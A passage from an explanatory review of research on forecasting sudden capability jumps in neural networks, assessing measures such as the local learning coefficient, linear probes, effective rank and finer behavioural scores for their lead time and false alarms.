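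The 3-million-parameter model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. At four training checkpoints, the researchers projected these lists onto a two-dimensional map, where tokens with similar lists lie close together. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that completed a repeated pattern separated from the others. The researchers also found a group of spaces and line breaks on the maps, which led them to a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens. Three more models trained with different random seeds developed in much the same way.

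The maps can reveal a structure that nobody was looking for, which is an advantage over the prefix-matching score, since that score can only detect induction heads. It is less clear that the maps could give advance notice, because they come from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and most of the circuit's formation falls between two of them.

All three studies of language models used the same small architecture. The largest Pythia model in the induction-head study by Aoyama and colleagues had about 2,300 times as many parameters as that architecture. A larger model learns many more things at once, and their effects on the LLC could overlap and hide the plateaus, much as many separate jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve.

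### Whether the LLC leads or follows in grokking

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of all three studies, had the original idea of dividing training into stages by the LLC. In the paper with Hoogland, he and his colleagues argue that the LLC can reveal developments that the loss does not show. Grokking is a useful test of this claim, because training loss stays close to zero while the network changes from memorising to generalising.

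Cullen and colleagues tested the LLC on two-layer networks that add modulo a prime, most often 53. The neurons squared their input. In the free-energy formula, a memorising and a generalising solution with equal training loss differ mainly in λ log *n*, so a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lower LLC. Grokking would then be a move to a simpler solution, and the LLC should fall.

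Cullen and colleagues calculated the local learning coefficient (LLC) from training examples alone, yet its curve closely followed the loss on unseen examples, and both fell at about the same time. This held for different primes, network widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay. An observer without a test set could therefore have used the LLC to see that the network was beginning to generalise, which training loss would not have shown.

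This supports the claim that the LLC reveals hidden changes, but because the LLC curve follows test loss, it gives little warning of a change in test loss. The peak before the LLC falls could be an earlier sign, but an observer can recognise it only after the curve has turned down, and with noisy estimates that may take several checkpoints. Cullen and colleagues didn't build an alarm from the peak or measure lead times and false alarms. They say their theory explains which solution training favours, not how gradient descent gets there, so it can't predict when the change will happen.

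They also found that higher learning rates led to less severe grokking and a lower peak in the LLC. Their severity score is the average gap between training and test accuracy over the whole run, but they set it to zero if final test accuracy is below 95%. A run that never generalises therefore gets the same score as one that generalises immediately. A low peak and a short delay may occur together because the learning rate affects both, and in any case the height of the peak is known only once the LLC has started to fall.

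A fixed LLC threshold would be hard to set even for this one task. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of both solutions. With a prime *p* and *K* neurons, the memorising solution has an LLC of at most *pK*/2, while the generalising solution has (3*p* − 1)/2 for each active neuron. With *p* = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the LLC is at most 27,136 for memorising and 79 per active neuron for generalising. By this calculation, generalising can be simpler only if fewer than 344 neurons stay active. In their experiments, the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A generalising solution could therefore have a far higher LLC in a wide network than in a narrow one.

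The computation needed to estimate the LLC is another obstacle to using it during training. In Cullen and colleagues' standard setup, one estimate takes three sampling runs of 700 steps each, or 2,100 steps, while the network trains for about 900 steps between checkpoints. If a sampling step takes as much computation as a training step, estimating the LLC at every checkpoint takes more than twice as much computation as training. A developer could measure less often, but would then know the timing of any change less precisely.

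Lakkapragada tested whether free energy is related to how long grokking takes. He borrowed an idea from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy, and proposed that the logarithm of the time between memorising and generalising should vary linearly with the difference in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. The line sloped in the direction he expected but fitted the data poorly. He repeated the test on 60 very small networks that go through several transitions in one run. The sign of the slope depended on how he identified the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

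The chemical analogy suggests why the fit was poor. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, while their difference in energy shows only which state is favoured. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work. His test also used the LLC from after the jump, so even a perfect fit would not have forecast the jump. The 332 networks that didn't grok could have served as negative runs, but he calculated LLCs only for the networks that did.

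## Probes and geometric measures of hidden representations

The LLC describes the loss around a network's weights, while probes and geometric measures describe its activations. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information, such as the carry in an addition. Geometric measures describe the overall shape of the activations, such as how many dimensions they use, and researchers can compute these measures without knowing what the activations mean.

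### Intermediate results that appear while the loss is flat

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the list of activations, the probe computes

*w* · *x* + *b*

and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training on examples with known answers, without changing the network. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

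In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten textbook algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication, breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point) and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They ran 18,544 training runs with different amounts of compute and never repeated an example within a run. On six of the ten tasks, the best loss achieved improved little over a wide range of compute budgets and then dropped steeply. Single runs showed the same pattern. These plateaus are in the loss itself, so they don't come from marking answers as right or wrong.

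For each task, Naidu and colleagues trained probes to read the intermediate values that the standard algorithm computes. In binary addition, one of these is the carry. To add 3 and 1, written 11 and 01, the algorithm first adds 1 + 1 in the right-hand column, writes 0 and carries 1 to the next column. Probes could already read the carries for the early columns while the loss was on its plateau. The researchers use the term "quiet features" for values that a network learns during the plateau. Other quiet features were the queue of points still to explore in breadth-first search and, in the largest-sum task, whether the previous number was negative. The researchers suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks need every part to work, so a network that gets some carries right still makes errors until it learns the rest.

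To find out whether the networks use these values, the researchers removed them by ablation. They replaced the activations *x* with the nearest point at which the probe's total is zero:

*x*\* = *x* − ( (*w* · *x* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖² ) *w*.

For example, if *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *x* = (2, 1), the total is 10. The formula gives *x*\* = (0.8, −0.6), where the total is 0, so the probe's output favours neither class. The researchers compared this damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

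| Task and input size | Value removed | Extra change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number was negative | −4.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
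| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |

Quiet features depend less on hindsight than Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss does. The carry is part of the textbook method for addition, so researchers could train a probe for it before any network had learned to add. But they couldn't tell from the textbook which values a network would learn early. During the plateau in the largest-sum task, the networks learned whether the previous number was negative. They learned the running maximum, which is central to the algorithm, only when the loss was already falling, so monitoring it would have given no warning.

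Many of the probe results compare separate runs with different compute budgets. At the end of a run with a budget just below the critical one, therefore, a probe could read the carries but the model could not add. In Howe's classification, this run stopped too soon. Naidu and colleagues set no alarm threshold and had no runs in which the task was impossible to learn, so neither the lead time nor the false-alarm rate is known.

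It is also unclear whether the finished network uses the early carries. Ablation can only reduce accuracy that a network already has, so the large drops in the table come from networks that had learned the task. For many quiet features, the probes got worse again at the largest budgets, though they were still better than probes on random networks. The researchers suggest that these networks may have switched to representing the same value in another way.

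### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Making the network itself produce the right output is a more demanding test than a probe. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* with small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

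The researchers used a trained classifier to judge the colour and size of each generated image. This let them plot each checkpoint with colour accuracy on one axis and size accuracy on the other. When size differed more than colour, the models first learned to produce the right size but still got the colour wrong. Their path across the plot then turned sharply towards images with both properties right.

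Around this turn, Park and colleagues could already make the models produce small blue circles by directly altering the models' internal representations, although ordinary prompts still failed. They call this a hidden capability. The models first acquired the ability to change one property independently of the others, and only later learned to do so when prompted. A workshop version, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models* (Park, 2024), describes the capability as appearing long before the behaviour.

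This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the rest of the network has to be able to use the altered representation. If someone with access to the weights can bring out a hazardous skill by intervening in the activations, the skill is already a risk while it is hidden, and a warning based on answers to prompts would come too late.

The turn in the path would be less useful as an alarm. Researchers compute it from the model's outputs, so it measures behaviour in detail rather than the model's internals, and they need later checkpoints to recognise it. They could try an intervention at any checkpoint, but they would have to know which ability to look for. Park and colleagues present the extension to large generative models as a hypothesis. They note that it fits one result, in which language models did poorly on several tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection until researchers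 prompted them to reason step by step.

### Learning a representation and learning to read it

*Two Speeds of Learning*, a preprint, separates these two kinds of learning mathematically. It writes a network as

*f*(*x*) = *W* φ(*x*),

where φ(*x*) is the list of activations just before the last layer and *W* is the last layer's weights, called the readout. A probe trained on φ(*x*) is an alternative readout for the same activations. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the representation is better than the network's own answers suggest, and the readout is what holds it back.

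The preprint also measures the quality of the representation without using the readout. The activations for each possible answer form a cloud of points. The critical dimension is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which flat boundaries can still separate these clouds at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means the clouds are easier to separate.

In networks that grokked modular addition, the composition of permutations, or sparse parity, the critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. By the time test accuracy began to rise, roughly 20% to 80% of the fall had happened on training examples, and 5% to 50% on unseen ones. Meanwhile, the readout was adapting mainly to the training examples. This resembles what Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition, where memorised answers hid a partly working circuit.

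The representation therefore improves before behaviour does, but it isn't clear that an observer could use this. If only 5% of the fall in critical dimension on unseen examples comes before the jump, noise might hide that early change. Nobody can calculate the percentage during training, because it depends on how far the critical dimension will eventually fall.

The preprint also describes a jump that this kind of measure would have missed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by multiplying the starting weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy rose late and reached about 80%, although a support vector machine, a much older method, gets close to 98% on MNIST. Before the jump, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. With normal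 starting weights and the full dataset, the delay disappeared. A late jump can therefore happen because the readout recovers from bad training conditions, even if the hidden representation has not improved beforehand.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Probes could read the next bit of the first number in both the 16-bit and 32-bit addition networks. Removing that bit did no more damage than removing a random direction in the 16-bit networks, but it lowered accuracy by 92.7 percentage points in the 32-bit networks.

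The probe may also do part of the computation itself, which complicates a result in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks and probed them at the last checkpoint before they learned each one. When the smallest network was only 49% accurate at comparing two numbers, a probe on its activations reached 94%. But Billa acknowledges that probes do well on this task even when the network's weights are random. The task has only three possible answers, and a trained classifier can learn to work them out from activations that merely preserve the input. Naidu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every probe with one trained on a random network.

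Billa's comparison also scores the network on whole answers but the probe on individual tokens. In the smallest network, the probe for multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit number was 76% accurate per token, while the network got 44% of whole answers right. Most of these products have three digits. If errors on different digits were independent, a network that was right on 76% of digits would get 0.76³ = 44% of three-digit answers right. (Billa doesn't report this calculation.) The gap may therefore come entirely from the scoring. On copying five digits, the same calculation gives a whole-answer accuracy of 35% for the probe, but the network scored 0%, so scoring probably doesn't explain every case.

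To train a probe, someone also has to choose what information to look for and supply examples labelled with the correct answers. Howe tried a probe that needs no labels, but it failed its confirmation test. Geometric measures need no labels because they summarise the activations without extracting any specific information from them.

### Effective rank

Suppose researchers run 200 inputs through a network and collect the activations in a table with one row per input. The table's singular values measure how far the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If only a few singular values are large, the network is using few of its available dimensions.

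Effective rank, or RankMe, turns this into a single number. It divides each singular value σᵢ by the sum of all of them to get a share *p*ᵢ, and then computes

RankMe = exp( − sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are all equal. With four possible directions, the formula works out as follows:

| Singular values | Shares | Effective rank |
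|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 each | 4.00 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 0.81, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 1.99 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Effective rank is almost the same for two equal directions as for one dominant direction and three weak ones, so researchers can't infer the structure from it alone. However, it is quick to compute, taking about one second per checkpoint on Billa's smallest network, compared with 11 seconds for the LLC. Researchers can calculate it during training, without the finished network, and can focus it on one ability by choosing inputs that require it.

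### A collapse that comes before everything

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on all eight tasks at once, each with three levels of difficulty. This gives 144 combinations of task, level and size. A combination counted as learned once accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. The networks learned 142 of the combinations, some by step 100 and others as late as step 56,000.

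On every task, effective rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The networks often learned easy tasks, such as copying and sorting, during this collapse, and learned the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic) later. Billa reports that the collapse came before learning on every hard task at every model size, and concludes that effective rank shows whether a capability is coming, but not whether it will come before or after others.

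But an event in the first 1,000 steps of every run will come before anything the network learns later. The definition makes this order almost inevitable, since Billa searches for the curve's low point only within the first 10,000 steps. Any task learned after that counts as a success for effective rank, regardless of the curve's shape.

One way to test the claim is to compare effective rank with a baseline that gives a warning at step 1,000 of every run. The 100% figure applies to the middle level of difficulty. An appendix gives 89% for two of the sizes, which matches eight out of nine combinations when all three levels are counted. The last column below is calculated from the steps at which Billa reports each task was learned.

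| Parameters | Hard tasks learned after the collapse | Hard tasks learned after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1.8 million | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 7.4 million | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 25.2 million | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 85 million | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The clock does exactly as well as effective rank at all five sizes, although it measures nothing about the network.

Billa's success rate counts eight combinations for the smallest network instead of nine because it leaves out two-digit multiplication, which that network never learned. This is the only real failure in the experiment, since the other unlearned combination was in a run that stopped early. Billa reports the same collapse for all tasks at all sizes, including multiplication on the smallest network, so an alarm based on the collapse would have gone off for an ability the network didn't learn in 100,000 steps.

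The collapse also gives very little information about when a network will learn a task. Early effective rank separated easy tasks from hard ones with 93% agreement, but among the hard tasks it predicted the order of learning no better than chance. Even the same task can take very different numbers of steps to learn. In Billa's main run, the smallest network learned to add three-digit numbers at step 7,500, but a network of the same size needed 19,500 steps in the baseline run of another experiment.

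Billa compared effective rank with four other measures on the smallest network. A measure of the loss's curvature and a measure of how varied the gradients were also changed before the network learned each hard task, but they were noisier. The effective rank of the gradients changed first in only three of eight cases, because its low point came between steps 5,700 and 9,400. The LLC showed no distinct change whose timing could be compared. The comparison favours whichever measure changes earliest, since it doesn't penalise changes that would have happened whether or not the network learned the task.

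The result also depends on how learning is defined. If a task counts as learned when the log-probability of the correct answer reaches the midpoint between its initial and final values, the collapse came first for only 22% of hard tasks at 85 million parameters. Billa rejects this definition because accuracy at that point is typically 0 to 15%. That is reasonable for deciding when a network has an ability, but tracking the log-probability would often have given an earlier sign of change than the collapse did.

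Billa's explanation of how low the collapse goes is also open to doubt. On modular arithmetic, effective rank fell to about 2 at every model size, and Billa connects this to the two dimensions of the circle that Nanda and colleagues found. But one dominant direction and a few weak ones would also give an effective rank of about 2. The smallest network reached its lowest effective rank more than 2,000 steps before it learned even the easiest modular arithmetic, so there is little reason to assume it was already using a circle.

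To test whether the collapse starts at the output and spreads inward, Billa froze one layer of the smallest network during the first 1,000 steps. With one random seed, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, both delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence for the output-to-input explanation. It also doesn't settle whether the collapse matters at all.

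### The gap of 49,000 steps

Billa looked for the same pattern in three Pythia language models. Effective rank collapsed between steps 32 and 256 on all seven sets of test prompts, but none of the sets showed a delay between the collapse and learning. Billa attributes this to the tasks being too easy. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks and found one that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late. In this benchmark, logical deduction from BIG-Bench Hard, the model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. Its accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training.

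On these prompts, effective rank reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that this was about 49,000 steps before the ability emerged, apparently counting from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. Counting from the low point to 50% accuracy, as for the small networks, would give nearly 143,000 steps. Both leads are long mainly because the chosen task was one the model learned late, so anything else that happened in the first 1,000 steps would have had about the same lead.

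The early signal can be misleading, because it was very similar in the 410-million-parameter model and the larger model, but only the larger model ended up with the ability. The smaller model's effective rank on the same prompts also collapsed at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, with a low point of 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. But its accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then fell to 4%.

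Billa considers the curves' similarity across model sizes an advantage, because a small model could show what to expect from a large one. Ranking the sets of prompts by effective rank gave the same order in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models and nearly the same order in the largest. This consistency could help developers notice a faulty training run, but it is a weakness for predicting abilities, since a measure that barely changes with model size can't explain why a larger model learns something a smaller one does not.

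### An even earlier signal with the same problem

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, another unreviewed single-author preprint, proposes a signal that appears within the first 60 steps of grokking experiments. Yang fits clusters of equal, adjustable width to the activations. If the clusters are wide compared with the spread of the activations, their centres all settle on the same point, but if they are narrow enough, that arrangement becomes unstable and the centres move apart.

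Let β be the precision of the clusters, which is 1 divided by their variance, and let λ be the variance of the activations in the direction where they spread most. The centres can separate once β exceeds

β_c = 1/λ.

For example, if λ = 4, β_c is 0.25. Clusters with a variance of 10 have a precision of 0.1 and stay together, while clusters with a variance of 2 have a precision of 0.5 and can split. Yang's signal is the ratio β/β_c, which can be computed without labels. The alarm would go off at the first step where this ratio exceeds 1.

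Yang trained networks on modular addition, with three runs for each setting:

| Weight decay | Share of pairs used for training | Ratio exceeds 1 at step | Grokking at step | Final log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 37 | 8,900 | 4.49 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36 | 38,150 | 4.07 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54 | 1,250 | 4.45 |
| 0 | 30% | 36 | Never | 6.07 |

Thousands of steps before most of these jumps, the ratio crosses 1, but it does so just as early in the runs that never generalise. Those runs also finish with the highest ratio. They lasted only 50,000 steps, and some runs with weak weight decay took longer than that to grok, so Yang can't rule out that they would have generalised with more training. Even so, the time of the crossing doesn't indicate whether the jump will come after 1,000 steps, 40,000 steps or not at all.

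Yang argues that one can forecast grokking by combining the ratio with the strength of weight decay. With 30% of the pairs used for training, the delay was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23, which gives about 9,000 steps at a strength of 1.0 and 152,000 at 0.1. But like the formula for induction heads by Aoyama and colleagues, this formula forecasts from settings chosen before training. Its only input is weight decay, so the internal signal does not help predict when grokking will happen.

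The ratio may be more useful for detecting damage. When Yang gradually degraded an image model's representations, the ratio changed eight epochs before the model's clustering accuracy did. Yang also found that early measurements could forecast feature quality in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's activations as combinations of a few features. The features that responded most consistently to one part of speech after 5% of training usually still did so at the end. These measurements help identify which features will be easy to interpret, but they don't predict when a model will gain an ability.

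### Recovering training phases from many measures

Researchers can also combine general measures to look for patterns that no single measure shows. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 quantities from the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This statistical model assumes that training moves through a small number of unseen states, each with its own typical values for the measurements. For example, if a measure is 4.6, 4.5, 4.6, 2.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2 at successive checkpoints, the fitted model might have three states, with changes after the third and fifth checkpoints.

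Hu and colleagues applied this to 40 runs of the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied. The runs took different routes through the states, and the route was related to when the network generalised. In runs that went straight from the starting state to the final one, the overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations. It fell by less on one slower route (0.6) and by more on another (2.1). These differences between routes are more informative than a collapse that looks the same in every run, because they distinguish early jumps from late ones.

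However, Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting convergence from earlier steps. They fitted the states to complete runs, then related the time spent in each state to the time at which accuracy passed a threshold. To use the states as a warning, they would have to define them on one group of runs and identify them in new runs using only the checkpoints up to that point. The variation between runs also depends on how the network is trained. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier took the same route, and small changes to the training method made grokking much less dependent on the random seed.

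*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a study on the ICML website, uses hidden Markov models to compare 53 measures that require no knowledge of the task. The researchers tested how well each measure recovered the phases of training, first on modular addition and then on a version with several languages. By changing each language's share of the data, they could make the jumps for different languages happen separately or overlap.

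When the jumps overlapped, all 53 measures became worse at recovering the phases. Three of the most consistent were the LLC, prediction entropy, and a measure of effective dimension similar to effective rank. Prediction entropy is calculated from the network's outputs and describes how widely the network spreads its probability over possible answers, so a measure of behaviour did about as well as the best internal ones.

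Recovery also got worse when the researchers fitted the hidden Markov model directly to validation accuracy, which suggests that the statistical method causes part of the decline. The measures themselves may still be informative. A method that assigns each checkpoint to one state may be unsuitable when a network is halfway through learning one language and just starting another. Such overlap is probably common in large language models, and a monitor that can't separate overlapping changes could detect a change without showing which ability is about to appear.

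## Whether finer tests of behaviour give the same warning

An internal measure that changes 5,000 steps before accuracy gives no extra warning if the score on a finer test of the model's answers changes just as early. This happened in Aoyama and colleagues' study of induction heads, where the average rank of the correct token changed at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. Finer tests are also more practical because they don't require understanding the network's mechanism.

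### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer earns a mark only if all *L* tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

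accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Answers with full marks | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the first row to the second, the model eliminates three of its five errors, but its score rises by only 11 percentage points. Eliminating another 1.5 errors adds 49 points. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times in ten.

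Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. A larger test set showed that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The researchers acknowledge that errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

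Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench and found that over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since it partly depends on how often the benchmark uses those scores. In a more direct test, they re-scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, and they don't rule out that language models can have real ones.

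The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints within a single training run. In Billa's networks, for example, the log-probability of the correct answer rose well before accuracy did.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a normal test will record a success rate of zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method they call PassUntil. The model attempts each question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 400, the estimated success rate is 2/400, or 0.5%.

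They then derived how this rate should grow with the number of parameters *N*. If the loss on every token of the answer falls as a power of *N*, the success rate is

exp(−*c* · *N*^(−α)),

where *c* and α depend on the task. Plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log *N* should then give a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models. Hu, Liu and colleagues fitted it to models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. One version used a single curve for the whole test and the other a curve for each question, with help from the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare.

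| Task | Actual score | Single curve | Curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), first model series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second model series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The nearly exact forecast of 5.987% is the best of the eight. The other seven were off by 2% to 21% of the actual score. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting, or about 2.6 times the training compute, since the researchers trained each model on data in proportion to its size. Still, forecasting this way improves on a test that gives every small model a zero, as conventional scoring does on Emoji Movie.

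The method works only where guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement. The method also requires a way to check thousands of attempts automatically.

Success rates also accelerated relative to the formula's straight line on five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would make growth slow down instead. They therefore proposed that a model may contain several circuits for the same task and succeed as often as the best one does.

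To see how this would affect a forecast, suppose circuit A succeeds at a rate of exp(−10 · *N*^(−1/4)) and circuit B at a rate of exp(−100/*N*), where *N* is size relative to the smallest model.

| Relative size *N* | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | Almost 0% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4% | 37% |

Up to *N* = 16, the model's success rate comes from circuit A, and a perfect fit would forecast 4% at *N* = 100, but the actual rate would be 37%. More sampling of the small models would not correct the forecast. An internal measure that detected circuit B while it was still the weaker one would provide information that the success rate doesn't contain. However, Hu, Liu and colleagues fitted curves to the accelerating tasks only after the fact, and they call their test of the two-circuit hypothesis superficial.

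### Fine-tuning weaker models

Training a weak model directly on a task can also reveal an ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) compared models given only a few examples in the prompt with models trained further on the task (fine-tuned). Both performed near chance until their pretraining loss, the loss on general text, was low enough. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss, and so at an earlier stage, and using more fine-tuning examples moved that point earlier still.

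Snell and colleagues modelled the loss at which performance starts to rise as

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other constants come from the fit. To forecast a model that gets no fine-tuning, they set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt. As an illustration, take *k* = 0.05, α = 1 and *C* = 1.70. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples starts to improve at a loss of 2.05, and one fine-tuned on 100 examples at 1.93. With five examples in the prompt, the formula gives 1.78, a level that no model may have reached yet.

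They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which was at or near chance on all four benchmarks they used. They then compared its forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability actually appeared. By leaving out later checkpoints, they measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the models used for the forecast |
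|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are useful leads, but the larger models were known to have learned all four benchmarks, so there were no negative cases and the false-alarm rate is unknown. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast without knowing the outcome. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems, and the formula predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to test the forecast.

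PassUntil and the fine-tuning method forecast across model size or compute, and neither study tried to predict a jump later in the same training run. The fine-tuning method could probably be adapted to do this, because its checkpoints come from one run and it forecasts the pretraining loss at which a jump will occur. A developer could extrapolate the run's loss curve, which is usually smooth, to estimate the step at which the run will reach that loss. Developers would still have to measure the lead time and false-alarm rate of such a forecast.

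Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up an internal change that would have happened later, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. If the ability is already there, the fine-tuned model would provide a forecast and also show what someone with access to the weights could already get the model to do, as the altered activations did in Park and colleagues' image models.

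### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Later work has confirmed that scoring explains some jumps but not all, as Barez and colleagues also concluded. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues evaluated checkpoints of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. Performance on eight improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, it stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, at all three model sizes. When the researchers re-scored MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark by the probability of the correct option, that probability also stayed flat until the same loss. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

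The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that a falling Brier score does not always mean the model is getting better at the task. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, gives it a probability of 70%, and gives each of the others 10%. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to be less confident and gives every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although the model is no better at identifying the right option. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real jump in ability, and this might account for part of what Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA.

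The loss threshold of 2.2 is a kind of behavioural warning, because a developer who has trained one model past it can expect the next model to start improving on MMLU at about the same loss, if the training data and tokens are the same. But the threshold is unknown for an ability that no model has shown yet.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed single prompts through the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, ten runs for each size. On a prompt where the model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. A continuous score didn't remove the jump. (They plotted the probability rather than its logarithm, however, and a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would still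 look like zero.)

At this checkpoint spacing, the relevant attention patterns gave no advance warning either, because they appeared in the same interval as the jump. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one gave the earlier model most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the attention patterns caused the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that networks of the same size learned the task at very different times, and that some of the smaller ones never learned it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a related effect in networks that learn to add numbers longer than those in their training data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. If 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, average performance rises smoothly, although hardly any single network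 performs at an intermediate level. The curve across model sizes can therefore be smooth even if every run that succeeds jumps sharply.

### When the loss itself is flat

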